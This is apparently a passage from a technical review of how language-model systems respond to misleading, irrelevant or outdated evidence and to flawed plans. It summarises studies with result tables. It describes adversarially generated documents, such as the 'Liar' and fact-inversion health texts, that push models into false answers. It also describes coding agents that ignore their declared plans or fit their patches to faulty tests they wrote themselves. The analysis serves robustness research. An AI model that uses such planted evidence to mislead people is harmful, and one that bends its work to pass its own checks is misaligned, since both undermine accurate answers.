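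The models abstained much more often on HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that a swapped name disturbs the chain of facts in a question that needs several steps. A simpler explanation may be that HotpotQA questions need two passages, and the misleading condition supplies only one, in edited form. A model could abstain because half the evidence is missing, not because the name was swapped. If so, the Natural Questions figures are the better measure of how models respond to misleading evidence.

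Setiawan checked 200 swaps by hand and found 13% incoherent, such as a war between Indonesia and the Samuel Adams Brewery. Without the incoherent swaps, the models answered slightly more often, so clumsy edits don't explain the results.

### The price of the two checks

The next table averages the results over the three models and two datasets. The last two columns show the percentage of questions on which each policy abstains, counting only questions that a model answered correctly under explicit abstention with supportive evidence.

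| Policy | Answered, misleading | Answered, supportive | Good answers lost, supportive | Good answers lost, degraded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2 | 91.7 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Explicit abstention | 41.6 | 79.3 | 0 (by definition) | 8.7 |
| Reasoning about sufficiency | 37.8 | 78.5 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| Conflict check | 13.3 | 33.4 | 49.8 | 55.7 |
| Entailment check | 14.0 | 54.7 | 31.0 | 51.4 |

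Step-by-step reasoning helped little, probably because it focused on whether the passages contained enough information. They did, so more reasoning about that question wouldn't reveal the swap.

The two checks cut the answer rate to about a third of the level under explicit abstention, but they also discarded many good answers because the models' unaided answers were unreliable. Without passages, the models were usually wrong, yet when they answered they reported an average confidence of 91 out of 100. For example, a model might wrongly recall that Dusty Springfield sang the song. If it answers "Tami Lynn" when given the accurate passage, the system discards that correct answer because the two answers disagree.

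Setiawan confirmed this for Llama on Natural Questions by giving the entailment check the true answer instead of the unaided answer. With supportive evidence, the loss of good answers fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, and the system still answered only 6.9% of the misleading questions. But with degraded evidence, the loss fell only from 63.9% to 58.3%. The entailment model may label passages as contradictions when they are merely on the same topic, though Setiawan didn't inspect the passages.

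The checks can also miss false evidence when the model's memory is unreliable. If the unaided answer happens to match the planted name, the entailment check finds no contradiction. For Llama on Natural Questions, none of the answers that passed this check on misleading evidence was correct. Without passages, Phi-4-mini declined to answer 95% of the HotpotQA questions, so the checks usually had no unaided answer to compare and left its answer rate almost unchanged.

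### False health documents and larger models

We can't tell from GRAB-RAG whether larger models resist misleading evidence better. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including GPT-5, on 49 questions about whether a treatment works. There were 22 questions about COVID-19 and 27 about general health, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy.

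Each model answered first with no document and then with one. Helpful documents were web pages that agreed with the medical consensus, and harmful documents were pages that contradicted it. The researchers also used six kinds of adversarial document, which were deliberately misleading texts generated by a language model. One kind, fact inversion, reverses the factual claims in a helpful document. Another, called Liar, is written from scratch to argue for the wrong answer. For neutrally worded questions, the table gives the percentage of replies that another model judged to have taken the correct side.

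| Document | GPT-5, general | GPT-5, COVID-19 | GPT-4.1, general | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | Llama 3 8B, general | Llama 3 8B, COVID-19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.6 | 86.3 | 88.9 | 86.3 | 81.6 | 90.8 |
| Helpful | 98.7 | 94.8 | 98.2 | 95.3 | 93.9 | 91.2 |
| Harmful | 43.4 | 80.2 | 37.7 | 70.3 | 38.3 | 57.9 |
| Fact inversion | 37.1 | 82.9 | 34.5 | 78.8 | 27.9 | 64.3 |
| Liar | 2.6 | 31.1 | 4.4 | 19.2 | 0.4 | 19.2 |

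On general health questions, GPT-5 scored barely higher than an 8-billion-parameter model. One harmful web page roughly halved its score, and a Liar document reduced it almost to zero. This is good evidence that larger models follow false documents too. However, a reply that only summarised a false document would probably be marked wrong, so the scores may partly reflect models interpreting the task as summarising the document.

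GPT-5 held up much better on the COVID-19 questions. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained their models more to resist misinformation about the pandemic. That seems plausible, but each set has so few questions that other differences between the sets could also matter.

Adding a sound document alongside the false one helps, because it gives the model something to compare. Only GPT-4.1 was tested this way. On general-health questions worded in favour of the truth, it took the correct side 1.7% of the time with a Liar document alone. Adding a helpful document raised that to 39.1% when it came first and 45.0% when it came second, still less than half the time.

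### How irrelevant text lowers accuracy

Irrelevant text can lower a solver's accuracy, even though skipping it should be easier than handling other faults in the evidence. Freda Shi and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) that one irrelevant sentence in a school maths problem could have this effect. However, Florin Cuconasu and colleagues found in *The Power of Noise* (2024) that adding random documents to a prompt sometimes improved the answers.

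In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the model. Their running example is the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is". A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The researchers put different text in front of the sentence and recorded the change in the logit for "Berlin".

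| Text placed first | Change in Berlin's logit |
| --- | --- |
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

If no other logit changed, each figure would also be the change in Berlin's log-odds. A drop of 2.3 would then lower Berlin's probability from 80% to about 29%. The longer sentence about computers lowers Berlin's logit nearly as much as the false statement about Munich does, but the false statement may be more harmful because it also introduces a rival answer.

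The explanation involves attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to the point where it predicts the next one. Each head divides its attention among the earlier tokens in shares that add up to one. In the five models the researchers examined, an irrelevant sentence left the models' stored information about Germany intact, but a small group of heads, which they call intrusion heads, shifted some attention to that sentence. These heads then gave more support to words connected with computers and less to Berlin. Berlin lost support mainly because the question contributed less, while the sentence about computers hardly counted against it.

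This suggests blocking attention to the irrelevant text. If a head gives that text a share *a* of its attention, blocking it removes the text's contribution and multiplies everything else the head passes on by 1/(1 − *a*). With *a* = 0.2, the rest grows by 25%. Kukreja and colleagues blocked about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the context in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Across four benchmarks, this recovered on average 57% of the accuracy that the models had lost to irrelevant text.

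Replacing the model's internal state at the final token with the state from a run without the irrelevant text recovered 97.6% of the loss. But producing that run requires already knowing which text to leave out. Blocking the ten heads avoids this problem, but it requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have. It may also hurt when a prompt contains both good and irrelevant text, as a solver prompt does. In a related test with twenty heads, blocking both a helpful and an irrelevant sentence made the correct answer less likely in three of the five models.

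Larger models also lose accuracy. When an irrelevant sentence was added to maths problems, Llama-3.1-70B fell from 57.8% to 40.8% and Qwen2.5-72B from 90.0% to 84.0%. But the test required the answer in the first token, so the models couldn't write out their reasoning. Smaller models lost accuracy even when they could. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 64% to 47%, and blocking the heads brought it back to 59%.

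Other models cope well with irrelevant text. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), open models had to follow a four-step chain of rules among a growing number of irrelevant ones. Several, including Gemma 3 27B and gpt-oss-20b, still scored 100% with 128 irrelevant rules. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 dropped to 65% with 64 irrelevant rules, even though its developers had trained it to reason before answering.

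A distractor's similarity to the question often matters more than the amount of distracting text. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added distractors to 11 existing benchmarks. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, a random document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 87.3% to 85.0%, while a passage that a language model had written specifically for the question lowered it to 37.4%. The researchers removed passages that would help with the answer, but some of the remaining passages may have supported a wrong answer, which would make them misleading rather than irrelevant.

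The pattern doesn't hold for every model. On another set of multi-step questions, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70.0% to 41.0% with random documents but only to 63.3% with the tailored ones. Lee and colleagues also gave models tools, which improved scores on clean prompts. On prompts with distractors, the models did worse with tools than without.

In maths problems, the most damaging irrelevant numbers are those about someone or something close to the subject of the question. For example, the problem about Rebecca's working hours might include a sentence about how long her brother worked. That sentence would be true but irrelevant to the answer, and it would closely resemble the sentences about Rebecca's own hours. *DAGGER* (2026) reports error rates between 46% and 94% for this type of irrelevant number, depending on the type of model.

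### True passages that lead to wrong answers

A fact from the wrong date is harder to classify under these definitions. Suppose a question asks for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, which was $9, and the passage gives the rate for 1 January 2016, which was $10. If the passage includes the date, it is accurate but doesn't bear on the question, so it is irrelevant. If it reads only "California's minimum wage is $10", it supports a wrong answer and is misleading, even though it was true when written. The classification depends on whether the solver can detect the mismatch from the text it has.

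*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models miss a mismatch that the text makes explicit. It paired each of 959 multiple-choice questions with three passages: a sound one, a true one about a different time, place or namesake, and a false one. The last two pointed to the same wrong answer. For a question about 2015, for example, the true passage would give $10 for 2016 and the false one would give $10 for 2015.

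The test covered six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On questions that the models answered correctly without any passage, the true passage led them to the wrong answer 29.3% of the time, and the false passage did so 75.4% of the time. Adding the sound passage cut these rates to 0.9% and 21.0%. The rate with the false passage was 38.1% when it came before the sound passage and 3.9% when it came after.

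Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether the true passage applied to the question. The models recognised the mismatch in only 62.4% of cases. Even in those cases, they chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time when they had to answer from the passage alone. They had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning, so a model that reasons first might do better.

Reasoning doesn't remove the problem, at least when facts change quickly. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested three reasoning models on 144 questions in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*. They included the evidence needed for the answer in every prompt and varied what came with it. One question was about the record for Album of the Year wins at the Grammys. An outdated page showed two people tied on four wins, while a newer page gave the record among artists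 only, which didn't answer the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Added to the sound evidence | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 70.8 | 70.1 |
| Outdated pages | 64.6 | 63.9 |
| Outdated pages and pages that miss the question's terms | 55.6 | 61.8 |
| The same, plus old pages with new dates and invented claims | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0 | 34.7 |

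Outdated pages with correct dates lowered performance by about six points. The large drops came when the researchers put new dates on old pages and invented claims, which removed the easiest way to recognise a bad page. This fits the distinction between dated and undated facts, although the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the false dates and the invented claims. *HoH* (2025) reports that models often repeated outdated passages with confidence when a search returned nothing else.

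A true passage about a namesake can mislead in a similar way. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) gave models documents about different people with the same name and asked questions such as where Michael Jordan was educated. The models often merged facts about different people. If the question specifies the computer scientist and the passage mentions basketball, the solver can discard the passage as irrelevant. If neither indicates which Jordan it is about, the passage is misleading for anyone who meant the other one.

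The ReWOO run about the 1989 comic book failed in much the same way. The article on *The Rocketeer* may have been accurate, but it was about the wrong film.

A passage can also be partly correct. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) distinguishes evidence that replaces each sentence with a contrary statement from evidence that keeps the original sentences and adds contradictions of half of them. The added contradictions are noticeable because the passage then contradicts itself. An error is harder to catch when a false sentence replaces the true one and the rest of the passage is correct.

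The passage about Anne Archer is of this type, since it still contains Tami Lynn's birth date and birthplace. It would still correctly answer a question about where the singer was born. Whether a passage is misleading therefore depends on the question as well as the text, and a solver that accepts or rejects whole passages will either accept false details or discard true ones.

True details left in an altered document sometimes help the model. One of Setiawan's edits replaced the football coach Don Shula with "Linda Warren", but the next sentence still mentioned Shula's retirement. The fact-inversion documents in the health study may also have kept some accurate material. On general health, GPT-5 took the correct side 37.1% of the time with those documents and 2.6% with documents written from scratch. Amirshahi and colleagues attribute the greater effect of the documents written from scratch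 to their more fluent and confident writing, so leftover truth may not be the main reason for the difference.

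## When the plan itself is wrong

A solver can miss the right answer even when all its evidence is true, because the plan gathers the wrong information. In the ReWOO run about the 1989 comic book, the plan was sound but a worker picked the wrong title. The table gives four invented examples of the opposite case, in which every step returns a correct result but the plan is flawed.

| Fault in the plan | Question | What the plan does | Result | Correct answer |
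| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks the wrong question | Which mountain is tallest from base to summit? | Looks up the world's highest mountain | Everest, 8,849 metres above sea level | Mauna Kea |
| Assumes a fact that the source lacks | How many people lived in Shrewsbury when Darwin was born there in 1809? | Takes the population from an article that gives only the latest census | The modern population | A figure from the early 1800s |
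| Omits a step | Who became US president at a younger age, John F. Kennedy or Theodore Roosevelt? | Looks up only Kennedy | Kennedy was 43 | Roosevelt, at 42 |
| Puts steps in the wrong order | A shop takes 20% off a 500-dollar bicycle and then subtracts a 50-dollar voucher. What is the price? | Subtracts the voucher, then takes 20% off | 360 dollars | 350 dollars |

A solver could notice each of these faults by comparing the plan with the question, as long as the Shrewsbury figure comes with its date. The solver can fix only the bicycle problem using the prompt, because the question contains all the numbers. The other three need information that no step collected, so the solver would have to supply it from its own knowledge.

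That works for Roosevelt, whose age any current model is likely to know. But suppose the question compares the ages at which two village mayors took office, and the plan looks up only the first, who was 43. The prompt is identical whether the second was 42 or 50, so a solver that knows nothing about the second mayor can't distinguish the two cases, and any name it gives is wrong in one of them. Reading the prompt more carefully can at best lead it to abstain. Software that replans after a failed tool call doesn't help either, because every call succeeded.

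Faulty plans are common even with strong planners, as GPT-5's results in Sun, Wang and colleagues' planning tests showed.

### Plans that rest on guesses

An up-front planner has to guess about whatever it hasn't seen. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied such guesses in a text game called Coin Collector. The agent has to reach a coin in a named room, but it doesn't know how the nine rooms connect. Some agents could use only connections they had observed. Others had to plan the whole route at once and fill in the gaps, and more than half of their plans included a connection they hadn't observed. The task required them to guess, so that figure is little evidence of recklessness.

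The researchers also gave some models statistics about the layouts, for example that room 3 is west of room 8 in 83% of cases. In one version of the test, the model wrote a formal description of the rooms, and a conventional planning program computed the route from it. This kind of description has no easy way to express a probability, so the model had to include each connection or leave it out. The models often entered the likelier connections as if they were certain. Huang and colleagues conclude that models treat such statistics nearly as facts, but including a connection that holds 83% of the time is a reasonable choice given that constraint.

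The risk of error grows with each such guess. If a route depends on four connections, each with an independent 83% chance of being right, the whole route has only a 0.83⁴ ≈ 47% chance of being right.

With the statistics, agents that guessed needed about 40% fewer model calls than the cautious ones and solved a similar share of the problems, though with more failed attempts. All the statistics were accurate, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens when a planner relies on false ones. The game also rejects impossible moves, so the agent learns that its guess was wrong, whereas a search engine will usually return something even when the query is based on a false assumption.

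### Altering a coding agent's plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, altered plans deliberately and on a large scale. Their agents had to fix real bugs, using software called SWE-agent that lets a model read files, edit code and run commands. The standard plan has four phases:

- **Navigation:** find the code responsible for the bug.
- **Reproduction:** write a test that fails because of the bug.
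- **Patch:** edit the code.
- **Validation:** run that test again and write further ones.

The researchers compared eight settings. One used the standard plan and one used no plan. Five made one change each to the standard plan: leaving out reproduction, leaving out validation, moving the patch ahead of reproduction, adding runs of the project's existing tests at the start and end, or adding a summary of the changes before submission. The last repeated the standard plan to the agent every five steps.

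The experiments tested GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a 24-billion-parameter coding model, on 497 bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 31 from the harder SWE-bench Pro. The total of 21,120 runs matches ten runs per model on each of the 528 bugs, with three runs for the standard plan and one for each other setting.

Unlike a solver, these agents see every result and can depart from the plan at any point. The plan is also the same general workflow for every bug. The study therefore tests missing, extra and misplaced steps, but not false assumptions about a particular question.

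To measure how closely a run followed its plan, software labelled each action with a phase. On a sample of 320 actions, its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two human annotators. The compliance score is the geometric mean of three fractions:

- **Coverage** is the share of the plan's phases that occur in the run.
- **Order** is the largest number of phases that first occur in the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
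- **Fidelity** is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together. It falls when the agent does things that the plan doesn't mention.

In one failed run, the agent began reproduction at step 1, navigation at step 5, the patch at step 8 and validation at step 10. All four planned phases occur, so coverage is 1. The plan put navigation before reproduction, so the first occurrences in planned order are 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequences, such as 1, 8, 10, contain three of the four steps, so order is 3/4. If the run had no phases from outside the plan, fidelity is 1 and the score is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91.

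In another failed run, the agent went straight from navigation to the patch and submitted it. Coverage and order are both 2/4 and fidelity is 1, so the score is 0.25^(1/3), or about 0.63 out of 1. Since a run can skip half the plan and still score this high, values around 0.75, which are common in the study, don't indicate close compliance.

### Whether a bad plan is worse than none

With the standard plan, DeepSeek-V3 resolved 191 of the 497 bugs (38.4%). Removing the plan lowered success for all four models. Liu and colleagues also conclude that a bad, incomplete plan does more harm than no plan at all, which rests mainly on the two settings with a missing phase. This is how they describe the changes from the standard plan:

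| Model | No plan | Reproduction left out | Validation left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | Minor drop | Notable drop | Large drop |
| Devstral-small | Minor drop | Notable drop | Smaller drop than without reproduction |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Substantial drop | Drop | Slight drop |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Largest drop of the four | Substantial drop | Lowest success of the four |

An incomplete plan can hurt a model more than having no plan, and GPT-5 mini fits this claim best. It did almost as well without a plan as with one, but much worse with a plan that left out validation, which it normally uses to catch and correct bad patches. Devstral-small also did worse with a plan that left out reproduction than with no plan. DeepSeek-V3 is an exception, because it did better with a plan that left out validation than with no plan.

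DeepSeek-R1's results are weak evidence about the effect of a bad plan. When the plan omitted reproduction, the model wrote malformed tool calls in 349 runs, about 70% of the total, and the software eventually ended such runs. The same problem appeared in 413 runs, or 83%, when the researchers only added a summary at the end, which comes after the repair and could hardly have misled the agent about the bug. The model seems to have been sensitive to changes in its prompt, whether or not they made the plan worse.

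The summary had little effect on the other three models. Adding test runs helped only a little and could lower success in models that didn't already run tests. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often ran the existing tests without being told to.

Moving the patch step before the reproduction step moderately lowered success for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small. DeepSeek-V3 resolved 196 bugs, up from 191, but a difference that small means little because the agents' results vary a lot between runs. Over three runs with the same standard plan, the outcome changed for 19% of bugs with GPT-5 mini and 42% with DeepSeek-R1. On the 323 bugs where DeepSeek-V3's outcome was the same all three times, reordering changed its success rate from 38.3% to 38%, or about one bug.

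GPT-5 mini resolved 34 bugs only when it had no plan, Devstral-small 28, DeepSeek-V3 23 and DeepSeek-R1 11. Of these, the models had consistently failed to resolve 4, 16, 4 and 7, respectively, with the standard plan. Luck could explain some of those too, since a model that resolves a bug one time in five has a 51% chance of failing three times in a row.

For the rest, Liu and colleagues found a consistent pattern when they read the runs. The standard plan told the agent to write a test that reproduced the bug. The agent wrote an incorrect test, then kept changing its patch to satisfy it. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, possibly because it had seen the fix in training. The step was sensible, but the model couldn't carry it out properly and so produced evidence that misled it. A planner can cause the same problem by assigning a worker a step it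 can't do properly.

The results from SWE-bench Pro add little to the comparison because the researchers kept only bugs that at least one model had resolved with the standard plan, which favours that plan over the others. Compliance was on average 13% lower there, perhaps because the agents spent most of their effort on repeated navigation and patching.

### Obedience or habit

One explanation for the harm is that models follow plans too closely, so if a plan leaves out a useful step, the model does too. Another is that models rely on habits from training, and a plan that doesn't match those habits disrupts their work.

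The best evidence that models follow a supplied plan even when it is incomplete comes from GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which wrote reproduction tests more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only that phase. The incomplete plan seems to have suppressed a step they would otherwise have taken.

Other results suggest that the models have habitual ways of working. Without a plan, Devstral-small still went through all four phases in most runs, while the DeepSeek models mostly went straight from navigation to the patch. Even when the plan put the patch before the reproduction test, Devstral-small wrote the test first. GPT-5 mini often skipped that test on easy bugs even when the plan included it, but followed the plan more closely on hard ones.

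Whether a plan omits a necessary step depends partly on the model that receives it. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote at least one new test in about 83% of its tasks, while GPT-5.2 did so in only 0.6%. Their resolution rates were close, at 74.4% and 71.8% respectively. A plan without a reproduction phase would match how GPT-5.2 usually works.

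Agents also depart from plans they wrote themselves. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three open models write a plan and then act one step at a time with the plan in the prompt. On tests of household tasks, bug fixing and one kind of web browsing, the models carried out all the planned steps in order in only 12 to 45% of runs, even though extra actions in between were allowed. On a second web benchmark, the range was 42 to 68%. The models were less likely to follow longer plans. The measure is rough, since two people who checked 100 of the runs agreed with each other only modestly.

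Having a plan in the prompt made little difference to success. Across the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, it raised the success rate in six and lowered it in six, with changes from −2.4 to +4.4 percentage points. Oota and colleagues also tested software that made the agent carry out a complete up-front plan without revising it. In nine pairings this did better than leaving the plan in the prompt, in two it did worse, and in one it did equally well. If the main problem were that models follow plans too closely, enforcing the plan should have lowered success more often. But the models wrote these plans themselves, so the test did not cover plans with deliberate faults.

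It may also be hard to tell in advance which plans are bad. On the household tasks, a language model graded DeepSeek-V4's plans at 2.84 out of 3 on average, yet the agent succeeded only 48% of the time with the plan in its prompt. For individual tasks, the correlation between a plan's grade and success never exceeded 0.18. The grader may have missed real faults, or the agent may have carried out good plans badly.

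Execution alone can cause many failures. In *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents a library of 1,000 tools and a reference plan for each of a set of invented online-shopping tasks. Claude Sonnet 4, working through the plan with ReAct, chose the reference tool in 66.4% of the steps that needed one and reached the correct final result in 29.3% of tasks. Their method raised success to 54.0% by returning to the steps where the model had been least certain and trying other tools. It returned to those steps only after software found that the final result didn't match the reference, a signal that a solver answering a new question doesn't have.

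A plan can help when it comes from the agent's own experience. In *Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (2025), an agent first tries to fix a bug, then condenses that attempt into a short plan and starts again with the plan in its prompt. This consistently raised the share of bugs resolved. Such a plan should suit the model's habits, but it also contains what the agent learned about the bug on its first try, so either could explain the gain.

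Coding agents' habits seem to explain more of the results than obedience to the plan does, although omitting a phase from the plan can clearly suppress a useful habit. When Liu and colleagues repeated the standard plan every five steps, success rose for all four models, but compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3. Closer compliance therefore does not seem to explain the gains in the other three models, where the reminders may have helped by redirecting the agent to the bug after it had strayed.

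The balance may be different for a solver. It can't write a test or look something up out of habit, so it can fill gaps in the plan only from its own knowledge. Its habits can affect only how it reads the material and what it answers.

### Warning the solver about the plan

The published solver prompt calls for caution with both the plan and the evidence, but the stated reason concerns only the evidence. A solver that takes this reason literally would look for irrelevant passages in the Kennedy biography without checking why there was no biography of Roosevelt.

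Liu and colleagues varied the plan's content and how often the agent saw it, but they didn't warn the agent in any of their eight settings that the plan might be wrong. A direct test would pair true evidence with either a faulty or a sound plan, with and without a warning, and count corrected answers separately from abstentions.

How much a warning is likely to help depends on the fault. For the bicycle, it could lead the solver to redo the calculation and get the right price, if the solver has room to reason before answering. For the village mayors, it could at best lead the solver to abstain. An instruction to check whether the evidence covers every part of the question would be more useful there than a general call for caution.

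## When evidence contradicts what the model already knows

A solver given only one passage can usually recognise a false claim only if the claim conflicts with what the model already knows. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. To test for it, they ask the model a question without a passage, then ask again with a passage that supports a different answer. The second answer can match the first, the passage, or neither.

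The number of answers a model changes after reading a passage means little by itself, because some changes correct a wrong answer and others replace a right answer with a wrong one. A model that always copied the passage would make every possible correction, but also every such mistake. Setiawan's conflict check also compares the model's answer with the passage's, but nobody knows which answer is right when the check is run.

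### From clinging to yielding

An early study found that models often ignored the passage. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that a model answered correctly from a passage and replaced the answer throughout that passage with another of the same type. One altered passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answered "Germany". Their main measure was the memorisation ratio:

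M = p(original) / (p(original) + p(substitute))

Here p(original) is the share of replies that give the original answer, and p(substitute) is the share that give the substitute. If 20% of replies give the original, 50% the substitute and 30% something else, the ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or about 0.29.

Models trained on Natural Questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and models trained on a set of news questions did so up to 75% of the time. On questions from the training data or with answers that occurred there, the rate rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. But on questions whose answers had not appeared in training, one model's rate was only 1.5%. Much of the tendency to give the original answer therefore came from answers the models had memorised while training for this task. The rate also depended on the passages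 used in training. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports rates below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA for a model trained with several passages per question.

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that word swaps made the false passages too easy to dismiss. One swap produced the sentence "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." They asked eight models for an answer and background to support it, then had ChatGPT write a coherent new passage supporting a different answer. The models had to choose between the two answers or reply that they were uncertain.

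When GPT-4 saw only contrary passages, it kept its own answer in 8.9% of the cases where it chose either that answer or the contrary one. With one passage on each side, it kept its own answer 65.4% of the time, and with one passage for it and two against, 50.3%. A single supporting passage therefore made a large difference, but the model had written that passage itself earlier, and familiar wording may explain part of the effect. These percentages don't measure accuracy, because GPT-4 had answered 48.7% of the original questions wrongly without any text, so some of the contrary passages were true.

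*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) counted mistakes and corrections separately. It used 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, and altered the answers in the source documents by varying amounts. For example, it multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and changed names slightly or absurdly. The table gives percentages of replies.

| Model | Model right, passage wrong: followed the passage | Model right, passage wrong: kept its answer | Model wrong, passage right: followed the passage |
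| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 20.8 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 84.1 |

Claude Opus followed wrong passages about half as often as GPT-4o did, but accepted correct ones just as often. A model can therefore resist false text without rejecting more true text, at least when it has some sign of which text is true.

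Models are less likely to follow a document when its claim is implausible or when they are confident in their own answer. Asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document, when the correct figure was 30 mg. It accepted documents that gave 30 or 45 mg, but kept its answer of 20 mg when the document said 3, 12 or 300 mg. For every ten-point rise in the probability a model gave its unaided answer, it followed the document 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject.

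Wu and colleagues also tried choosing between a model's answers with and without the document by comparing its confidence in each. They first adjusted for models nearly always being more confident with a document. With both kinds of conflict weighted equally, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. GPT-4o wrongly followed the document in 10.7% of all conflicts, down from 30.4%, but wrongly kept its unaided answer in 8.5%, up from 2.1%.

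### False rules taught by example

A prompt can also teach a false rule through worked examples and leave the model to apply it. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FakeContext-Bench, a benchmark of 3,500 such prompts based on 700 false theories in seven subjects, from physics to history. Each prompt contains a theory, several examples that fit it, and a question whose real answer differs from the one the theory gives. An invented prompt in this style might present someone's personal theory that an object twice as heavy falls twice as fast, list the falling times of four objects, and ask about a fifth. The prompts never label the theory as false, but phrases such as "personal theory" suggest that it doesn't apply to the question.

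The main score, the Reality Rate, is the number of answers that match reality divided by the number that match either reality or the false theory. Answers that match neither don't count.

| Model | Real answer (%) | False theory's answer (%) | Reality Rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.57 | 40.43 | 55.08 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.31 | 49.71 | 44.78 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.17 | 53.23 | 42.39 |
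| GLM-5.3 | 37.37 | 54.51 | 40.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.40 | 56.54 | 37.13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.86 | 81.94 | 13.56 |

The correct rules come from school and undergraduate textbooks, so these models probably know most of them. The prompt format may better explain the failures, since a list of examples followed by one more question usually implies that the reader should continue the pattern. Some of the failures could then be misreadings of the task, though the answers are still wrong.

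Larger models did not have a higher Reality Rate when Li and colleagues tested the Qwen3 base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. From 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the models' score for learning from sound examples rose from 44.85% to 72.25%, while their Reality Rate fell from 27.58% to 24.12%. That fall of about 3.5 points is small, so it is safer to say that size didn't help than that it did harm.

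The examples influenced the models more than the stated theory did. Removing the examples raised the Reality Rate by 29.8 points on average, while removing the stated theory raised it by 7.5. Existing methods that train models to learn better from examples lowered the rate by as much as 15 points. Li and colleagues instead trained models on matched prompts, with the demonstrated rule applying in some but not others. Averaged over four models, this raised the Reality Rate by 9.2 points and the score for learning from sound examples by 5.8. Models can therefore improve at both, but the training relied on prompts that correctly indicated whether the rule applied.

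### How prior belief and evidence combine

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, propose a formula for how much a model's earlier view counts once evidence arrives. In one of their examples, the problem is 4 × 28 + 15 and a calculator reports 137, although the correct answer is 127. Before the report, the model gives each of these answers some probability, and the logarithm of their ratio is the prior margin. After the report, the margin in favour of 137 is:

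new margin = w × prior margin + t

The weight w is how much of the earlier view remains after the report, and t is how strongly the report shifts that view. In a rational reasoner, w is 1, because a report adds evidence without weakening the reasons the reasoner already had. Any doubt about the calculator should reduce t and leave w at 1.

In the nine open models that they tested on arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. If a model favours 127 over 137 by 20 to 1, its prior margin is −3.0, which shrinks to −1.2 when w = 0.4. A push of 2 then puts 137 ahead by about 2.2 to 1. With w = 1, the same push would leave the correct answer, 127, ahead by about 2.7 to 1. The pushes they measured were much larger, between 7 and 36, and would put 137 ahead at either weight.

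The formula implies that a model is more likely to accept a wrong value if it already assigned that value a high probability. Kawada and Kellis tested this by finding each model's most common wrong answer to a problem and comparing it with other wrong values about equally far from the correct answer. Gemma-4-31B accepted its most common wrong answer 65.4% of the time and the other values 6.4% of the time. Two 70-billion-parameter Llama models accepted their most common wrong answers in 99% of trials and the other values in 63 to 66%.

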